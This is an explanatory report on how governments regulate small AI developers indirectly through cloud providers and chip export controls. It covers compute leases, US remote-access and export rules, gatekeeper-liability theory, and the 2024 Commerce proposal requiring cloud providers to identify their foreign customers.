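# Regulating Small AI Developers Through Cloud Providers and Access to Computing Power

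## How small AI developers get computing power, and which rules reach them

Indirect regulation changes what an AI developer does through the duties or powers of another company that the developer depends on. For most small developers, that is the company that rents them computing power, or "compute". If a government requires these providers to check their customers, or decides which providers may buy AI chips, it affects the developers who rent from them, even where no AI law mentions those developers. The United States has created many of the rules that work this way. It began tightening its export rules on advanced chips in October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from Chinese companies, and changed those rules again in November 2026.

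A "small" developer here is a company or group outside the handful of largest AI companies. It trains its own models toward the frontier (the most capable models of the day) but doesn't own cloud-scale infrastructure. Such developers can still spend heavily, and one of the examples below has agreed to pay $150 million a month under a single compute contract.

### Training runs and the chips they need

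Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that finds them. The weights start out more or less random. The developer's software feeds in a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. The software repeats this for each batch, and a large run processes trillions of words. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

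A single chip would take far too long to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 800 years, while 10,000 of them would finish in a month. A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, and the chips have to pool their corrections after each batch before they start the next, so one slow link delays them all. Developers therefore need the chips close together in a data center, with very fast networks and a great deal of electricity. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that governments became interested in compute partly because this physical bulk makes chips easier to observe and restrict than data or algorithms.

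Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests. It does not require hardware as tightly linked as training does, and a developer can spread it over many sites. The same chips can often do either job, so the size of a rental does not show whether the customer is training a model or running one.

### How small developers get their compute

Most renting is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as their Chinese counterparts. People call what they sell "public cloud". Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that "public" here means open to anyone, as in "public house", rather than owned by the state. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI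 chips.

An ordinary cloud account is the easiest way to get computing power. A developer picks a region, meaning a cluster of data centers near some city, and pays for what it uses. This works well for experiments but less well for a big training run, because the region may not have enough chips. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed in 2023 or early 2024 said that hyperscalers were not the nearly all-powerful companies they had appeared to be. Some regions had few enough chips to limit both the number of customers and the size of model they could train.

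Developers with serious training plans therefore sign long leases. Reflection AI, a startup founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers to build open models (ones whose weights others can download), agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, put the total at $6.3 billion. SpaceX is not a traditional cloud company, but it owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and now rents out capacity there. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to 杨, in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and SpaceX's much larger contracts with Google and Anthropic have a similar exit clause. The three-and-a-half-year lease therefore guarantees capacity for only three months at a time, and a provider could end such a contract because it was worried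 about a regulator or because it had a better offer.

Three weeks later, Reflection signed a deal for more than $1 billion of computing capacity from Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, according to Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026). Nebius is Dutch and the other provider is American, which matters for any duty that binds only American providers.

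Contracts for inference can be much smaller. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, signed a $65 million-a-year agreement with the neocloud Crusoe in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). The agreement covers running the company's own Inkling models, and versions of the Chinese GLM model, on Crusoe's machines. That is about $5.4 million a month, under 4 percent of what Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX.

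Startups can also get computing power through credits, which are prepaid computing time from cloud companies. Some of these companies take equity in return or ask the developer to commit its spending to their cloud. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission described investment deals with such spending commitments in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is small now, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues also list Cohere, Hugging Face and Stability AI among the companies with "compute partnerships". Chipmakers can be investors too. Nvidia backs Reflection, and Reflection's rent pays for access to Nvidia chips, so Constantin placed Nvidia on both sides of the SpaceX deal. If a cloud company changes its terms, a developer will find it harder to leave when that company is a shareholder or when the developer's credits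 work only in that cloud.

Public programmes offer cheaper computing power, but less of it. Governments have funded scientific supercomputers since the 1960s, mostly for academic and military work, and did not design most of them for AI training. Newer schemes are intended for AI. The United States opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, mainly for researchers, and the European Union's AI Factories give startups time on public machines. These programmes are generally better suited to research and modest models than to training near the frontier.

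A developer can also buy chips and build its own cluster, as Meta did to train its early Llama models and as many smaller firms do on a smaller scale. This avoids the cloud provider, but an export rule can still apply when the chips are sold, though it may be harder to enforce at that point. One expert in the same interviews argued that any advanced chips entering China through grey imports were probably going into private clusters, since a public cloud that openly broke the rules would risk its other business with Nvidia.

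Laws that regulate AI developers directly usually determine whom they cover by training compute, revenue, or both. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models mainly on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many small developers train below these compute thresholds, and one that exceeds them may still earn far too little to meet California's revenue threshold.

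### Export controls, and how they follow a chip

An export control forbids sending a listed item to certain places, people or uses without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The exporter applies for a licence, naming the item, the buyer and the purpose, and BIS decides whether to grant it.

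A licence requirement can come close to a ban. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal, whereas case-by-case review allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve the export and attach conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. One condition printed in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive for domestic use. Another requires "know your customer" (KYC) procedures, under which the recipient of the chips must screen its users so that unauthorized parties cannot use them remotely. An export licence can therefore require customer checks without a separate law on cloud companies.

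These rules also apply outside the United States. A company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to someone else within the same country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can also cover goods made abroad if their makers relied on American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the penalty of about $36 million that Bosch received under this rule in June 2026. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in plants with equipment derived from American technology or software, and BIS concluded that the products needed American licences because Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would receive them. A version of the rule for advanced chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan,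 still applies worldwide after the November 2026 changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also required licences for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, repeated that this applies even when the company operates elsewhere. Sending these chips to a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence.

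In January 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Because the chips stayed where they were and the customer logged in from abroad, nothing had legally been exported. So for years, a company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a third country.

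The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that opening by attaching the licence to the chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center renting significant compute to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The duty continues after delivery: a data center that takes on such customers later needs a licence too. (Readers of the rule will meet the term "Super Intelligence" throughout. An executive order put it in place of "artificial intelligence".)

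The same document created a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. American cloud providers may therefore be able to get new chips more easily than Malaysian ones, even to serve a small developer in Kuala Lumpur with no Chinese ties.

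### The instruments in December 2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and a new control on the weights of some advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

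The other is Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) status, which BIS introduced in October 2024. It lets an approved foreign data center receive controlled chips under one general authorization, though the host country must also give Washington security assurances (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It is unclear whether the status still exists. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026), reports that the November rule removed the Data Center VEU framework, but also describes the rule as deleting the programme's caps. The original authorization may well have survived, because BIS presented the rescission as undoing changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which came three months after the authorization.

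| Instrument | Who bears the legal duty | Which developers feel it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification by cloud providers | US IaaS providers | Foreign customers, especially those training large models | Proposed January 2024; not in force |
| Licences for shipping advanced chips | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Buyers in listed countries; companies based in arms-embargoed ones, wherever they operate | In force |
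| KYC condition on chips for China | Exporter, who must show that the recipient screens users | Remote customers of the recipient | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Chip exporter; later, the data center's owner or operator | Tenants based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Five-country chip licence | Chip exporter, reexporter or transferor | Tenants of data centers without a US parent in those countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |
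| Licences for model weights | Exporter of the weights | Developers of certain advanced closed models | Rescinded November 2026; never enforced |
| Data Center VEU status | The approved data center | Its tenants | Created October 2024; reported removal unconfirmed |
| Acceptable-use policies | The customer, by contract | Every tenant of the provider | Private contract |

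## What it means to regulate through an intermediary

Regulation is indirect when the duty or power belongs to a company the developer depends on, even if no law lies behind it. If California penalises a developer for breaking SB 53, the regulation is direct because the duty was the developer's own. An example of indirect regulation is a cloud company refusing to start a training run until the customer names its owners. The cloud company might ask because a statute requires it to, because it could otherwise lose a licence, or because its own contract allows it. The developer sees much the same request in each case, but the reason for it matters a good deal once something goes wrong.

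### Duties, licences and contracts

The most familiar form of regulation through an intermediary is a legal duty to check customers. Examples include the US proposal of January 2024, which would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and the rules that make banks report large cash transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that American regulators did not enforce the bank rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. The penalty was for the bank's own failure to report, regardless of what its customers had done. A cloud company under such a duty would likewise be liable to the government for the checks it skipped. A developer it wrongly turned away could at least read the public rule and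 argue to the agency or a court that the rule did not require a refusal.

A government licence or authorization gives a company permission on certain conditions, and the company passes some of them on to its customers. One example was Data Center VEU status, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which required a data center to meet strict security requirements up front, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If such a data center turns away a startup because it cannot make sense of the startup's ownership papers, BIS has decided nothing about the startup, which is not a party to the authorization and may have no decision to appeal. The data center also has reason to read its conditions more strictly than BIS would, because it loses only one tenant if it is too cautious but could lose its supply of chips if it is not cautious enough.

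A provider can also enforce a contract term that no law requires. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could write AI safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. A developer that lost access to chips this way would have to rely on the contract for a remedy, and it may not provide one. For example, SpaceX can end its agreement with Reflection AI on 90 days' notice, so Reflection might have no claim even if SpaceX acted on a mistaken belief about what Reflection was training.

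A developer reading its cloud contract may be unable to tell which terms the provider chose and which a regulator asked for. That leaves it unsure whom to complain to, since the provider may have had no choice. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes regulators that require large firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and then punish the violations they find. Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system of this kind would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

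### Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper

Legal scholars were debating this kind of enforcement long before cloud providers rented out AI chips. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it, but who could stop it. Kraakman was thinking of people such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper, in this sense, is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

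Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what other providers it could turn to. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. A neocloud that rents a few thousand chips to a startup meets some of these conditions much better than others.

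*Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) argues that direct penalties tend to fail when the authorities cannot find the wrongdoer, when it is abroad, or when it has too little money for a penalty to matter. The first two conditions fit a developer behind a shell company much better than a San Francisco startup with named founders and a long lease, which a regulator could contact directly. The third can apply to honest startups too. If a small developer's model caused billions of dollars of damage, a court could take only what the developer had, so the threat of liability may not make it careful enough.

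The misconduct a cloud provider is meant to prevent is fairly clear under export controls, because the government objects to certain companies having the computing power at all. But a developer that trains below every statutory threshold may be breaking no safety rule, in which case it is hard to say what its provider should prevent.

Providers have some reasons of their own to be careful. They want to be paid, and Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check who the customer is. But a credit check shows only that the customer has money, and a provider that earns as much from one tenant as SpaceX does from Reflection has a strong reason not to ask awkward questions. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, counts the gatekeeper's financial dependence on the client it is supposed to monitor among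 the well-known flaws of gatekeeping. This dependence leaves providers with too little incentive of their own to check customers, which is a reason to impose a duty, but it also makes them less likely to carry out the duty diligently.

A provider can help prevent wrongdoing because it controls the machines and can close an account whenever it likes, but a small developer can often go elsewhere. Reflection signed with an American provider and a Dutch one within about three weeks, and a developer with enough money can buy its own chips. Hu notes that wrongdoers may look for gatekeepers who are less vigilant or easier to corrupt. If a provider cuts off a customer after the training run has finished, it cannot take back the weights. A provider also may not know that it should act, because it normally sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not the code or the data.

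Some checks are cheap because providers already count chip-hours for billing, but finding out who ultimately owns a customer takes staff. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The total for cloud providers would be much smaller because far fewer companies rent out AI chips than run banks, but a new neocloud would have few customers over whom to spread its compliance costs.

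Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, which here would include honest developers who face delays and refusals. Laidlaw (2010) argues in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that the traditional theory still gave too little attention to the rights of the people whose access gatekeepers control. Laidlaw was writing about search engines and internet providers, where much of the concern is free expression. A startup's interest in renting chips is more commercial, but the criticism still applies, because a provider could be good at stopping wrongdoers while regularly causing legitimate startups to lose their training slots.

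So the conditions fit a customer that hides its ownership and wants a large cluster, but they fit an openly run domestic startup poorly. Tuch thinks gatekeeper liability is generally very hard to justify to sceptical policymakers, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. For the domestic startup, the obvious alternative is to put the duty on the startup itself.

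How well a gatekeeper can do its job depends largely on how much the law requires of it. Zittrain explains that Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. A compute provider could be a decent bouncer, since checking a name against a list of barred companies is not difficult. A provider acting as a chaperone would have to understand the customer's model about as well as an accountant understands a client's books.

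Even a seemingly mild option like whistleblowing is hard to design, because the immunity offered for reporting can be too narrow or too broad. Tuch examined a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would report their suspicions about clients and receive immunity in return. If the immunity is narrow, reporting can make the gatekeeper's position worse, because the report shows that it noticed a warning sign and should have investigated further. If the immunity is broad, the gatekeeper can file a report and stop investigating. Tuch supported the proposal anyway. A cloud company that reported a tenant and kept renting to it would face the same problem, so any reporting duty would need to address it.

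### The case for using compute providers

Heim and colleagues see a weakness in enforcement because governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. They argue that compute providers could give governments a second source of information and a means of acting on it. For small developers, some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

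One is that frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power. This is well supported, but it doesn't establish how much less advanced models need. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models that didn't need massive computing power already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Heim and colleagues add that better hardware and software could reduce the need for large data centers.

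Heim and colleagues also argue that developers often rent from a small number of companies, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few providers. This argument is strongest for developers with no ownership or investment ties to their provider, which excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recognise the difficulty and call for extra outside scrutiny where such ties exist. However, they designed their scheme for the most powerful systems, while an independent check is easiest to get on smaller companies that rent without such ties.

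Regulating through providers also assumes that they can learn enough without reading a customer's code. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate the run's size, but could not confirm which data went into it.

Another argument for regulating AI developers through cloud providers is that airlines already verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records and act against illicit flows of money. These precedents show that governments can use private companies in this way, but they are weaker evidence that governments should do so here. Airlines have fairly definite rules about whom to keep off a plane, while governments have not agreed on what makes an AI developer unsafe.

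From all this Heim and colleagues derive four roles for a provider:

- A *securer* protects the developer's weights and data from theft. Small developers benefit from this, since few could afford comparable protection. The usual measures probably suffice against opportunists but not against well-resourced attackers.
- A *record keeper* stores information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to its developer.
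- A *verifier* checks what customers claim. If a developer says that it is training several small models, and the law covers only large ones, the provider can compare the claim with the pattern of use.
- An *enforcer* refuses, slows or stops access, for instance until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

A developer might hardly notice record keeping, but enforcement could put it out of business. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a provider may cut off access, and a process for appeal. They also separate enforcement from verification, because a violation may call for a milder response than cutting the customer off, and because a provider may need to act on police information that its own checks would not have found.

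One proposal for regulating AI developers through cloud providers used President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as its case study. The order made developers report large training runs and directed the Commerce Department to have cloud companies report foreign ones. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, removing much of the legal framework the proposal was meant to build on.

### Confidentiality and other countries

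Heim and colleagues say that their proposal is not ready to implement, and that some measures could affect confidentiality or invite government overreach. They respond partly by noting that frontier developers are companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This won't reassure a startup much, because the number of chips it rents, and when, may reveal its plans to its provider, which may be Google or Microsoft, both of which sell competing models. More detailed checks would require access to code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They hope this will eventually be solved by "confidential computing", which uses features of the chips to prove one fact about a workload while hiding the rest, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

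Heim and colleagues call international cooperation essential but leave most of the legal detail to others. If one country acts alone, customers may move to places with lighter rules, and some governments may advertise to attract them. Even close allies have struggled with privacy. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring data between the EU and the United States. Heim and colleagues consider a "club" in which only countries with adequate oversight could get the most advanced chips, though they worry about the effect on the American chip industry.

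The United States has since acted without such a club by issuing the remote access rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A Chinese-owned developer could still look for a provider that uses chips outside American control.

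### A customer check aimed at frontier training

Under Egan and Heim's earlier, simpler proposal, providers would run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on anyone using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The provider would establish who ran the company, who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it, and broadly what it wanted the chips for. Warnings could go off at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a customer that reached it without completing the checks would lose access.

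Providers would also report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. An ambitious new company with unfamiliar investors could show two of these signs without doing anything wrong.

Egan and Heim preferred know-your-customer (KYC) checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers because rented access is easier to control than hardware: a provider can turn off a rental at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. Microsoft had proposed KYC for advanced AI in its 2023 report on governing the technology, and its president, Brad Smith, had argued for it publicly. Egan and Heim hoped to build on this industry support, but they also advised the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry would not write its own rules. Microsoft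 could absorb the cost of such checks more easily than a new neocloud could.

When Egan and Heim proposed the scheme, it would have applied to only a handful of models. They reasoned that anyone who could spend $50 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4, could also handle the paperwork. A duty covering all cloud customers would also apply to students and hobbyists, and the 2024 proposal came close to that by including foreign customers of every size. Egan and Heim suggested a light check for all customers and a thorough one for those above the threshold.

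Spending has since passed their figure. Reflection pays SpaceX three times that amount in rent every month. A year of Thinking Machines Lab's contract with Crusoe also costs more than their figure. That contract is for inference, but a provider that only adds up chip-hours could mistake it for training. A threshold fixed at the 2023 level would therefore cover many more developers today. Egan and Heim expected the number to grow and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

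### Sellers, landlords, investors and hosts

Developers also depend on some companies that are not compute providers in the usual sense, such as chip sellers. A chip seller must get a licence to supply buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent, a requirement that the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes stayed in force while enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule was paused. This regulates developers indirectly, because the requirement can determine whether a developer gets its chips. After delivery, however, the seller cannot switch off the developer's access to them. If the developer later sends the chips abroad itself, the law regulates it directly as the exporter.

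A colocation landlord rents out space, power and cooling to customers that bring their own machines. It sells no computing power, but it can shut down the machines of a developer with thousands of chips in the building by cutting off the electricity. It is much less able to check what the developer is doing, because it has no chip-hours to bill and may see little more than a power meter. Heim and colleagues think power use can help estimate how much computing is going on, but only alongside other measurements. A landlord could reasonably report that a large cluster exists and who owns it, but it would be a poor judge of what the cluster was training.

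An investor that supplies compute clearly falls within the definition, and its shares may give it more influence than an ordinary provider has. But its reliability as a gatekeeper is doubtful, because it gains when the developer moves faster. Laidlaw observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships. If a developer owns its data centers outright, there is no separate provider, and inspectors would have to deal with the developer itself.

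Platforms that host finished models control distribution, and Heim and colleagues exclude services offering ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. A small developer may still need such a platform to reach its users, so requiring platforms to remove certain models would regulate the developer indirectly. A rule that punished hosts only for dangers they had noticed would encourage them not to look. Zittrain describes a similar problem in the 1990s, when one American court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, liable for an allegedly defamatory post, because it screened what its users wrote. Another court did not hold its rival CompuServe liable, in the mistaken belief that CompuServe could not screen uploads. The service known for policing its users was thus treated more harshly, until Congress changed the law in 1996. Even prompt removal of a model may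 come too late, since anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

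## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report some of the AI models those customers trained. The rule has not taken effect. In May 2026, the policy database AGORA still listed it as a proposal, under the name *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024).

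### Two executive orders

The proposal started as a measure against hackers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities, and it authorised the Secretary to restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks. The department asked for public views that September, received 21 comments, and took more than two years to publish a draft.

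By then President Biden had added requirements for AI. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, he directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The order also made providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president control transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency.

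The proposed rule is awkward because it combines two orders that need to cover different customers. A rule against hackers has to cover even tiny accounts, since a hacker may need only one cheap server for a weekend. A large training run needs thousands of chips, usually under a negotiated contract, so a rule about training could exempt almost all customers. The draft would require an identity check for every foreign customer and a separate report for the few who train large models.

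### Which companies would do the checking

The duties would fall on any "US person" that offers infrastructure as a service. The Department of Commerce defined US persons as citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. CoreWeave would therefore have the same basic duties as Amazon. American resellers would also count as providers, although they could adopt the identification programme of the company whose services they resell. Commerce considered exempting small firms but decided against it because hackers could use an exempt provider to attack others.

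A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as a US provider, and neither would a foreign company such as Nebius. But if Nebius sold computing power through a company organised in the United States, that company would be covered.

The proposal covers much more than access to AI chips. It applies to any processing, storage or networking service on which customers can run software they choose, even during a free trial. The Department of Commerce thought this definition also included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which pass on internet traffic for others.

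Foreign resellers are foreign companies or individuals that rent American cloud services and sell them on. American providers would have to make sure that each of their resellers ran its own identification programme. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

### What providers would have to find out

Each provider would write a "customer identification program" and follow it whenever someone opened an account. It would first work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

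Otherwise, the provider would collect at least the following about the foreign customer and any foreign beneficial owners before opening the account:

- the full legal name, and any other names a business uses
- the address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
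- an email address and telephone number

The provider would also log the IP address, date and time whenever the customer used or managed the account.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, as it chose. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, which it thought unduly burdensome. The provider would need only a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would have to set out what to do when it could not form that belief, including when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use, and what redress to offer. Since the draft did not specify the redress, a startup that wrongly failed the check would depend on its provider's own procedure.

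Providers would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. They would also recheck customers periodically and require them to report new beneficial owners.

Each provider would certify to Commerce every year that its programme was up to date. In the certification, it would report its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts with unverified owners, and the tools it uses to detect large training runs. A new neocloud would have to file this certification before opening its first foreign account.

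### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

A provider could avoid the identification duties if the Secretary of Commerce approved its programme for deterring abuse. The programme would look for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding. A provider would improve its chances of approval by cooperating voluntarily with the police and joining an industry consortium for detecting abuse. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time, and no exemption would cover the reports on AI training.

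The Secretary could also impose "special measures" banning accounts or setting conditions on them. These could apply to a foreign person who had used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people had done so. A startup could therefore lose its provider because of what other people in its country had done. Before imposing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider its effect on legitimate business, and it would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it. The draft is inconsistent about timing. Under the preamble, measures would take effect 30 days after publication, but the proposed regulation gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act.

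Providers that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $20 million training contract, the penalty could reach $40 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Providers would face no penalty under the draft for turning away an honest customer.

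### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that might produce a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

The definition of such a model is very broad. It lists capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, but also generating disinformation and helping with "social engineering" (tricking people into giving away access). Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of training compute, so the draft does not specify how large a training run would have to be to qualify.

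The Department of Commerce gave several examples of transactions that providers would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. Small developers often get computing power this way, and the investor would have to report the company it invested in. In another, a planned model doesn't meet the definition of a covered model, but it changes during training so that it does. A provider that trains models for customers would therefore have to keep monitoring the models after signing the contract.

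Providers would have 15 days to file a report, counted from the transaction or from when they learned of it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would contain the customer's identity, payment details and access logs, plus the following about the run:

- the estimated number of computational operations
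- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- how the weights will be stored and protected
- any security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code

Commerce could then ask for more, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

### A startup in Warsaw and a startup in San Francisco

Suppose a startup in Warsaw, owned by its two Polish founders, wants to rent chips from an American neocloud. The rule places no duties on the startup, but before it can log in, it has to give the neocloud details about itself and both founders, along with any documents the neocloud chooses to ask for. If an investor later buys a quarter of the company, the startup has to tell the neocloud, which then checks the investor too.

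Some months later, the startup books a training run large enough to require a report. The neocloud already has the names and access logs, but it probably has to ask the startup how much computation the run will take, how it will protect the weights, and whether anyone has stolen its code. The neocloud then passes the answers to the US government. The startup can start training in the meantime, because the draft has no approval step or waiting period.

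A San Francisco startup with two American founders only has to show that it is American. Once the neocloud has used "reasonable due diligence" to confirm this, the rule no longer applies to the account. The startup could train the same model as the Warsaw company, on the same machines, and the neocloud would not have to report it. This makes little sense if the worry is what the model can do, since the two models would be equally dangerous.

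Mixed ownership is more complicated. Suppose one of the San Francisco founders is a Canadian who owns 30 percent and moves back to Toronto. The company is still a US person, but it now has a foreign beneficial owner, so the neocloud would have to collect and verify that founder's details. It is unclear whether the neocloud would also have to report a large training run. The reporting duty covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and the company is not a foreign person, but the report form has a space for the customer's foreign beneficial owner. With penalties of twice the contract's value, a cautious neocloud would probably file a report.

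The Warsaw founders would gain little by setting up a company in Delaware, because they would still be its beneficial owners. They could legally avoid the rule by renting from a European company with data centers in Europe.

### What the checks would cost

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them a total of between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the upper figure, it counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it acknowledged that most probably sold no cloud services.

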